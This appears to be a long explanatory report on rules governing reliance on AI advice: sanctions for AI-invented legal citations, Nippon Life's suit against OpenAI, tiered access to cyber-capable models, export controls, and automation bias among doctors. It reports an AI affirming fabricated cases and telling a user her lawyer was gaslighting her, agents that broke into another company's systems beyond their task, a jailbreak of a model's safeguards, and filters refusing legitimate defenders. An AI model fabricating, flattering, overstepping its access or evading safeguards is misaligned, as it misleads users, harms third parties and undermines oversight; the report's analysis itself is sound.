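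Some courts now specify what must be checked in filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that Florida's court rules now require verification in filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) reports that a federal judge went further by barring lawyers in her court from using chatbots to compose real-time answers, after she caught one doing so during a hearing. A lawyer answering a judge's questions can't look anything up before replying, and the FDA refuses to exempt software for urgent medical decisions for much the same reason.

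### From ten invented cases to two thousand decisions

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, one of Mata's lawyers researched the reply with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. Several did not exist. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered that it was. On 22 June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He objected that the lawyers had cited cases nobody had read and had stood by those cases after Avianca and the court questioned them, but he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

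Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions around the world in which a party relied on material that AI had invented. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that the database held 116 decisions in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 by late December. The web page *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave a total of 1,545 by 4 June 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, found 2,184 on 12 October, 1,492 of them in the United States.

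Those totals work out to an average of 2.7 new decisions a day from May to December 2025, 5.3 from December to June 2026, and 5.0 from June to October.

Some recent sanctions are much larger than the one in *Mata*. A federal judge in New York imposed a sanction that ended the case of a lawyer who had filed false AI citations. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. An Ontario lawyer must pay the provincial law society $31,150 in costs, the highest such figure in Canada according to an expert interviewed in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

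Other judges have been milder or have used penalties besides money. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer whom a federal judge removed from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar (Law360 Pulse, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*) after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had breached their professional rules but fined only two of them, at $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors.

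These errors can also hurt clients. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer because an appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). A defendant in that position depends on the court taking his lawyer's account of the evidence seriously.

### Have sanctions reduced the problem?

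Sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases, though they may have slowed the growth. In 2023 Willison expected the publicity around *Mata* to warn other lawyers off, but two years later he called that assumption naive. The pace of new decisions about such filings has since stopped rising, while the use of AI almost certainly has not. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of the papers filed by people representing themselves, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release. If AI use is rising while the pace of decisions is steady, a shrinking share of AI-assisted papers is getting anyone into trouble.

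Better models would produce the same pattern even without action by judges, because they invent fewer cases. Charlotin's database also counts written decisions rather than bad filings. Some judges may have stopped writing about fake citations, and others may have started looking for them. The total includes both lawyers and people who represent themselves, whom Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had to filter out to study lawyers.

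Bigger fines may not persuade more lawyers to check briefs drafted by AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer charges $300 an hour and has a brief that a chatbot drafted, with a 5% chance of containing an invented case and a 50% chance that someone notices if it does. With a $5,000 sanction, as in *Mata*, her expected loss from filing it unchecked is $125. Confirming that each case exists takes perhaps 15 minutes, or $75 of her time. The check is already worth doing at that level, so a lawyer who skips it probably isn't weighing the costs, but trusts the tool or is in a hurry.

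Lawyers are harder to deter from citing real cases that a chatbot has misdescribed than from citing cases it invented. Suppose 20% of briefs drafted with a chatbot contain a misdescribed case, the other side notices one in ten of these errors, and reading every cited case takes three hours, or $900 of the lawyer's time. Even with a $39,000 sanction, the expected loss from not reading is only $780. The fine alone would not justify reading the cases, but the risk of damage to the client and to the lawyer's reputation would persuade many lawyers to do so.

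Automatic checks may do more than fines to stop invented cases. Charlotin offers a program that looks for hallucinated references, and a court could run something like it on every filing it receives. Answers from specialist software still need to be checked. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. They tested the tools in 2024, and newer ones probably do better.

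Invented citations are also about the easiest AI error to catch, because an opponent and a judge both have reason to look them up. No opponent reads a will or a letter of advice when a lawyer sends it out, so the database is a poor guide to AI errors in legal work outside the courts.

### Texas and the software that practised law

American states did not always require a licence to practise law. Kalish notes that in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court refused a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, and said the licensing law protected against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". As companies began to do legal work, states extended the rules to them. A 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services.

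The question arose with software in the 1990s, when Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than a hundred legal forms, including wills and leases. Users answered questions, and the program adapted the form to their answers. The Texas committee that polices the unauthorised practice of law sued, and in January 1999 a federal court in Dallas ruled for it in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology*. The judge found that the program did more than a book of blank forms because it selected and tailored documents for a particular person. His ruling did not depend on the quality of those documents. He barred Parsons from selling the program in Texas and rejected a First Amendment defence, treating the ban as content neutral, as the Second Circuit later treated New York's rules in *Upsolve*.

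The Texas legislature reversed the result within months. Under its 1999 amendment, creating or selling books, forms, software and similar products, online or otherwise, is not practising law if the products clearly and conspicuously state that they are not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. The Fifth Circuit then lifted the injunction.

A company that makes a chatbot could rely on this exemption, but might not succeed. Legislators in 1999 had in mind programs that fill in forms, and a court might see a conversation about one person's dispute as a service instead of a product. The exemption also doesn't depend on how good the program is. A program that invents law gets the same protection as one that lawyers have tested, as long as both display a prominent enough warning.

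New York's S7263 took the opposite approach to Texas, because telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. Another New York proposal would create a safe harbour based on disclosure, which would bring the state's law closer to Texas's.

### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

In September 2025 Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the state's ban on unauthorised practice of law, adopted a policy of generally not prosecuting developers of legal help tools. No other US jurisdiction had done so. Jessica Yates, the office's head, told the ABA Journal that developers are often not lawyers but can still give vital help to people on low and moderate incomes (ABA Journal, *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*).

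The policy is conditional, limited to three years, and doesn't concede that the tools are lawful. *Understanding Practice of Law Issue* (2026), guidance from the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel dated 8 September 2026, warns that providers could be engaged in unauthorised practice. It also explains that the office considers harm or potential harm to consumers when it decides whether to prosecute, so a developer whose tool injures people can't count on the policy.

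Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, encourage other states to consider something similar. Their toolkit comes from IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, and the Duke Center on Law & Tech, and draws on consultations with more than 250 people. They start from the shortage of affordable legal help. Over 75% of civil cases in state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer, and over 100 million Americans earn too much for legal aid but can't afford a private lawyer. Giving every household with a legal need even some assistance would require each US lawyer to do more than 900 hours of free work a year, up from about 30.

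Bednarz and colleagues accept that the ban on unauthorised practice protects consumers, but argue that it also shields lawyers from competition and scares off responsible developers, because "the practice of law" has no settled definition. Regulators can reduce that fear with an enforcement policy, without waiting years for the rules to change. The authors acknowledge that such a policy doesn't change the underlying law, can be withdrawn, doesn't bind a regulator's successors or other enforcement bodies, and gives developers no defence in a civil suit. Fifty different state policies could also add to the confusion they are meant to reduce.

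The toolkit separates general chatbots, which may give confident but wrong answers, from tools built for legal problems, which commonly have a narrow scope, clear disclaimers, some oversight by lawyers and a way to pass the user on to a person. A state could protect only the second group. That would reward careful design but leave out the tools people are most likely to have at hand. Bednarz and colleagues point out that many people don't recognise that their problem is a legal one. A tenant who doesn't know she has a defence to an eviction is unlikely to look for an eviction tool, but she may well describe her situation to ChatGPT.

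### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Colorado's policy would not stop civil suits like the one now before a federal court in Chicago. On 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026), the American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT had done for Graciela Dela Torre. The following account is Nippon's, and courts have not tested most of it.

Dela Torre had long-term disability cover through her employer. In 2019 she claimed for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and Nippon paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled under the policy. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she released it from all claims about the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

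A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case. He replied on 7 January 2025 that she had signed a release and the case was closed. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was, and she fired her lawyers.

ChatGPT then drafted a motion to set the dismissal aside under Rule 60(b), which lets a court reopen a final judgment on limited grounds. One argument was that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The part of the rule cited for this covers misconduct by an *opposing* party, so it would not apply even if this were true. On 13 February the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

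By then she had started another lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon. Nippon says she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in the closed case after the motion to reopen. In the new case, it says, she filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the judge to accept facts without proof. It alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of them. When Nippon's lawyer needed more time after an accident, Dela Torre asked the court to make him prove his injuries, and she later accused him of forgery.

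One of her papers cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 federal decision from South Carolina about an arbitration clause. No such decision exists at the citation she gave. When someone asked ChatGPT about the case, it supplied the same citation and a summary. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so anyone who checked only the name might have missed the error.

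Nippon claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, aided her abuse of the court process and practised law in Illinois without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants court orders to stop OpenAI from giving Dela Torre legal assistance and from practising law in Illinois.

In May OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), it argued that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI told the court that users agree not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to use ChatGPT to represent herself, and that it was up to the judge in her own cases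 to decide whether her arguments were proper.

OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT isn't a person and "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". That is an odd defence to a charge of unlicensed practice, since states require licences to keep people without legal skill from advising others. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, because it also praises ChatGPT as a research aid that improves access to justice. The accusation is only partly fair, as a legal textbook can be useful without practising law. Kalish makes a better comparison with a friend, who would plainly have broken the law by giving Dela Torre the same help.

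The claim about the settlement looks harder for Nippon to win, because it has to show that OpenAI knew of the settlement and meant her to break it. Nippon argues that OpenAI learned of the settlement from her chats, which it monitors, and showed its intent through how it trained the model. It also cites OpenAI's description of AI agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal. But those agents were pursuing a task in an evaluation, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended when ChatGPT drafted a motion for one user. OpenAI replies that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome.

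Nippon's choice of statute may also hurt its case. Kalish notes that Nippon relied on the Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 law about corporations, which seems the obvious fit for OpenAI. The case was still pending when Kalish's analysis appeared on 9 October 2026. No court has yet decided whether a developer practises law when its chatbot drafts a user's court papers.

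### What protects the opposing party?

If Nippon's account is right, Dela Torre's reliance on ChatGPT cost Nippon about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 for each court filing it counted. She could produce a motion in minutes, but Nippon's lawyers still had to read it and decide whether to answer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns other businesses to expect more suits like hers.

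The usual protections for legal advice concern the person who takes it, and they do much less for the person on the other side.

| Rule | Effect for the person taking the advice | Effect for her opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of lawyers | Her adviser has training and can lose the licence | Indirect, since a court can make a lawyer pay for a bad filing |
| Texas's notice | Warns her that software is no substitute for a lawyer | None |
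| Colorado's policy | Gives her more tools to choose from | None, though it leaves civil suits open |
| Rule 11, when she files the paper herself | Exposes her to sanctions | Legal costs, if the judge awards them and she can pay |

Dela Torre had a licensed intermediary, her lawyer, and he gave her the right answer. She could dismiss him because a court, unlike a pharmacy, doesn't require a professional's approval before a person acts for herself. A more prominent warning from OpenAI would probably not have helped Nippon either, because Dela Torre was willing to overrule her own lawyer and described ChatGPT to the court as a tool designed for people like her.

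OpenAI is right that judges can deal with bad arguments, and the judge in the first case rejected the motion to reopen within about three weeks. Judges can also order a persistent litigant to get permission before she files anything else. Such an order is a reliance rule in the strict sense, since it restricts only what she files. But it usually comes only after many pointless filings, when the opponent has already paid to respond to most of them.

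The order Nippon wants against OpenAI would prevent the expense, but like other bans on advice, it could also take help away from people with good cases. A narrower rule would make OpenAI pay the opponent's costs whenever a judge finds a ChatGPT-drafted filing frivolous. OpenAI could respond by training the model to ask whether the user has signed a release before drafting a motion, but training it to refuse to draft motions at all would be simpler and probably cheaper for OpenAI.

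## How do access rules work for security advice, where the user may be the danger?

Nippon says Graciela Dela Torre's motions cost it money because they were based on bad advice. In cybersecurity, good advice is more dangerous than bad advice to third parties who never consulted the chatbot. A correct explanation of how to break into a hospital's network helps a criminal who wants a ransom as much as it helps a tester the hospital has hired.

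Most reliance rules assume that the person acting on the advice wants to avoid doing harm, or at least avoid being punished for it. A doctor checks a dose because she cares about her patient and could lose her licence. An attacker has no licence to lose, and although breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most countries, the police often can't identify him or reach him in the country he works from. Developers have therefore turned to access rules.

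### Why a better model can do more harm

For medical advice, higher accuracy always made it more worthwhile to answer everyone. That isn't true of security advice. Suppose, for illustration, that one asker in a thousand is an attacker (q = 0.001), that a right answer is worth 1 to a defender (b), and that a right answer to an attacker does 2,000 of harm to somebody else (H). Wrong answers have no effect. If a is the chance that the answer is right, the value per question of answering everyone is

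a·[(1 − q)·b − q·H]

The term in brackets is about −1, so a model that is right half the time causes 0.5 units of harm per question, and one that is right 90% of the time causes 0.9.

Now suppose an access rule admits a share v of the defenders and a share s of the attackers. The value becomes

a·[(1 − q)·v·b − q·s·H]

If the rule admits 80% of defenders and 5% of attackers, the value at 90% accuracy is +0.63, and it stays positive until about 40% of attackers get through. But if the same answer could do a thousand times as much harm, for example by shutting down a power grid, the rule would have to stop all but one attacker in 2,500. This is a good reason for several levels of access, with stricter checks for more dangerous help.

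### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic offers the public a model called Claude Fable, whose filters block much security work, and gives its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos, only to users it has vetted. Under terms dated 6 October 2026, the company's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Two of them cover penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and red teaming, which imitates a real attacker more fully. Both can involve exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw.

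| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
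| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews now take longer | None |

An individual applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the work they want to do. Organisations must also confirm that they protect their accounts, and the requirements are stricter at higher tiers. The requirements for Red Team Access include background checks, devices the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic.

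A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs at least one piece of proof that it does security testing, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with no such proof can qualify if its business registration is at least a year old, it publishes information about its testing services, employs at least two certified testers, and can show a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. An in-house team must show that its employer runs a security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

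After approval, an administrator usually has to switch on access for particular staff. Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this retention for internal work.

Some output restrictions remain for everyone. No tier allows help with mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule will catch only attackers careless enough to reveal their intent.

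### One request, several answers

OpenAI launched its own scheme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the answer to one request changed with the user's access level. The user asked for working code to demonstrate a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. At the default level, ChatGPT refused and offered a program that checks whether a system has the flaw. For a verified defender, the model wrote the demonstration.

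The user then asked it to try the code on a live website. The verified defender's model declined and suggested a safer check of systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for more closely vetted users, built the tool and tested it on a practice server. The request included no evidence that the website's owner had agreed to a test. OpenAI relied on its earlier checks of the user and its limits on approved use.

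In August, OpenAI replaced those levels with two tiers, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models fulfil advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red, completed 95.0%. Blue approval therefore made almost no difference for these requests, and mainly spared defenders from filters that could block ordinary work such as investigating an incident.

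The rules have since tightened for stronger models. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), that means it can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. The table shows OpenAI's position as the company described it in late November 2026.

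| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

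Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. An independent researcher whom OpenAI has verified therefore gets no extra help from its newest general models.

### Selling the result without the model

Under Anthropic's terms, approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service. One option is a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model, review the results and give the finished work to the client, who never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

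The staff in a managed service resemble the doctor in the learned intermediary doctrine. They know more than the customer about the product, they can judge what it produces, and they usually study the customer's systems. They also control access better than many doctors, because the customer can't reach the less restricted model through the firm, while a patient can ask ChatGPT about verapamil without telling her doctor.

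One weakness in the comparison is that a doctor protects the patient from the drug, whereas the firm's staff may also have to protect strangers from the customer. If a client asks the firm to test a website that turns out to belong to a rival, the firm must refuse a paying customer. Anthropic can remove a firm that breaks its terms, but it may never learn that the test took place. It does ask the firm to name a company officer who signs off on the service, so it at least knows of someone who is responsible.

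Another option, which Anthropic calls a constrained product, replaces the firm's staff with software. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches without any way to ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower when they receive only a specific output. That seems right, although a patch can still help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what it fixed and then attack systems whose owners haven't installed it. For now, Anthropic accepts these products only at the Defense Access level and doesn't accept products that let customers prompt the model.

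OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak users from serving customers, but Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a partner programme for vetted security companies. In August, OpenAI let firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its models into security products and managed services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*.

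### Public schemes for testers

Governments and professional bodies vetted security testers long before AI developers did. CREST, a non-profit body that began in Britain, accredits testing firms and certifies individuals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs CHECK, which approves firms to test government and other public systems. A firm with neither can still work for private clients. Singapore is stricter, and since 2022 it has been a crime for firms to sell penetration tests there without a government licence.

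Singapore's licence is a reliance rule because it governs who may do security testing for others, whatever tools they use. It helps clients avoid dishonest or incompetent testers, but it doesn't stop a criminal from asking a model for help, since he isn't selling tests to anyone.

The private schemes partly depend on the public ones, because a testing firm can use its CREST or CHECK accreditation as evidence when it applies for Red Team Access. This saves Anthropic from repeating an assessment that specialists have already made. But accreditors check whether a firm tests competently and properly, and have had no particular reason to ask what would happen if someone stole the firm's login to an AI model, so Anthropic adds its own security requirements to cover that.

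### When the government chooses the users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

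The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order kept nothing from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. The order's cause is still in dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. These accounts are hard to check because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, the government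 didn't publish the order.

Defenders objected at once, and more than a hundred executives wrote to the administration that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, pointed out that security companies depend on foreign engineers and researchers. Nationality is also a poor test of whether someone is dangerous, since it would have excluded a British hospital's security tester and admitted an American criminal. The test makes more sense if the government was mainly worried about foreign intelligence services, but they can recruit or impersonate Americans.

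On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

The legal basis for the order remains unclear. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls traditionally cover things that move from one country to another. But Mythos 5's files stay on American servers while people abroad use it over the internet. Giving a foreign national controlled technical knowledge can count as a "deemed export" even if she never leaves the United States. Whether that covers a model's answers is open to debate.

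The White House has kept a role in deciding who gets new models. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for early access by "trusted partners" and disclaimed any mandatory licensing (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). But on 26 June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier* (Constantin, 2026) describes CNBC's report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now required government approval, although officials called participation voluntary.

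In August the administration agreed on the framework with leading developers but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are also secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that such a system could let the government secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse the other. The example is hypothetical, but outsiders could not rule it out without seeing the list. The think tank accepts that a president may need the power to restrict dangerous models temporarily, and wants Congress to make that power subject to disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic took a similar position in June. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models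 the framework covers among the unknowns.

### Defenders whom the filters stop

A filter meant to catch a rare kind of user will mostly block other people. Suppose 10 of 10,000 security requests come from attackers and the rest from defenders. A filter that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the defenders' will stop about 10 requests from attackers and 500 from defenders. That can be worthwhile if an attack would do more than fifty times as much harm as a refusal. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it used a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

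Access programmes are supposed to let those 500 through, but they do so only partly. Before GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test, even for approved users. Anthropic also tells approved users to expect some mistaken refusals.

The delay can be harmful. CyberScoop reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier version, found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within about two months of Anthropic giving it to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic started with about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, then added about 150 organisations in 15 countries. A small hospital outside the programme could benefit when a partner fixed software it used, but it couldn't use the model to check its own systems.

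### Who counts as legitimate?

A private company decides whether a security researcher gets its best tools, and its reasons may not all concern safety. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security tools, so they may be vetting their competitors. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and it publishes a list of evidence they can work towards.

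Reddie worries about the commercial incentives of companies in this position, but also notes that they may have expertise governments lack. The companies can see how a user behaves after approval, which a licensing authority usually can't. Neither company's programme now lets people it refuses appeal to a court or an ombudsman, though either body could hear such appeals without taking over the vetting.

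The entry requirements favour large organisations, which already have background checks, managed devices and security certificates. A skilled tester who works alone, with no accreditation and no CVE credit in her firm's name, can't get Red Team Access, because the route for smaller firms requires two certified testers. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The credits help with the cost of using a model but don't change the entry requirements. Secret government rules may add to large organisations' advantage. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the federal framework, while open-source developers were largely left out.

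### Approved accounts in the wrong hands

Identity checks establish who applied for access, but not who uses the account later. An attacker can steal a verified employee's login, or the employee can lend it or misuse it herself. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance per year of one of these happening. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is then about 2.5% with 25 accounts, about 7% with 75, and over 99% with 5,000. That explains why Anthropic limits the number of users in its two most dangerous tiers but not in Defense Access.

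Other precautions make a stolen login less useful. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts, so a thief needs the physical key as well as the password. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access from 15 December 2026, as it already does for the higher tiers. These measures do little about an employee who misuses her own account. To catch her, the developer has to monitor what she does, so its retention of users' data still matters after it has verified everyone.

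Even an honest user may not be able to keep the model within bounds, and checking the user's identity does not reduce that risk. In 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards pose risks through their own behaviour as well as through misuse. It advises customers to run these models in isolated environments and specify which systems the models may access.

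### Models that anyone can download

Every access rule depends on someone controlling the model. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the files that determine how it responds), anyone with suitable computers can run it without an account and train its refusals out of it. Reddie notes that nobody can then contain the model's distribution. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced the flaws in the Amazon report, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which published the weights of the original Kimi K2 in 2025.

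The value of an access rule therefore depends on how much more an attacker could do with the restricted model than with the best one he can download. If the two are equally good, the rule only inconveniences defenders, but if the restricted model is far better, the rule protects people for as long as that remains true. Anthropic said its April programme was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available.

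The federal plan would exempt lower-cost open models from vetting, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. One practical reason for the exemption is that the developers of such models may have little money for a review. But only a review before publication could keep a dangerous open model from attackers, because no government can recall the files afterwards. Hospitals and other users of vulnerable software have to install the fixes that defenders find before a comparable model is available to download.

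## Does a professional in the middle catch the errors?

Access rules for security tools restrict who can use them, but most other reliance rules depend on a trained person to notice bad answers. The FDA exempts software whose advice a professional can check, Illinois lets AI draft a treatment plan if a therapist approves it, and courts punish lawyers who sign briefs they haven't read.

Researchers have tested this expectation mainly on doctors, who usually do better with AI than without it. But a rule that requires a professional to review AI advice also assumes that her review improves the advice, and most experiments have not found that it does.

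### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and could also use ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

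Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and their leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time. Physicians whose recommendations had errors planted in half the cases scored 73.3%, and their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time. The second group's averages understate the effect of a planted error because they include the cases without one. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, its leading diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with errors.

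The EU AI Act relies on overseers staying aware of automation bias, but these physicians had recent training on the limits of AI, and many still made mistakes by following its advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without AI. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, reports that in a companion trial with 58 physicians, those using GPT-4o scored 71% and those using conventional resources scored 43%.

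Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment is better evidence of how radiologists react to a bad suggestion than of how often AI would mislead them at work.

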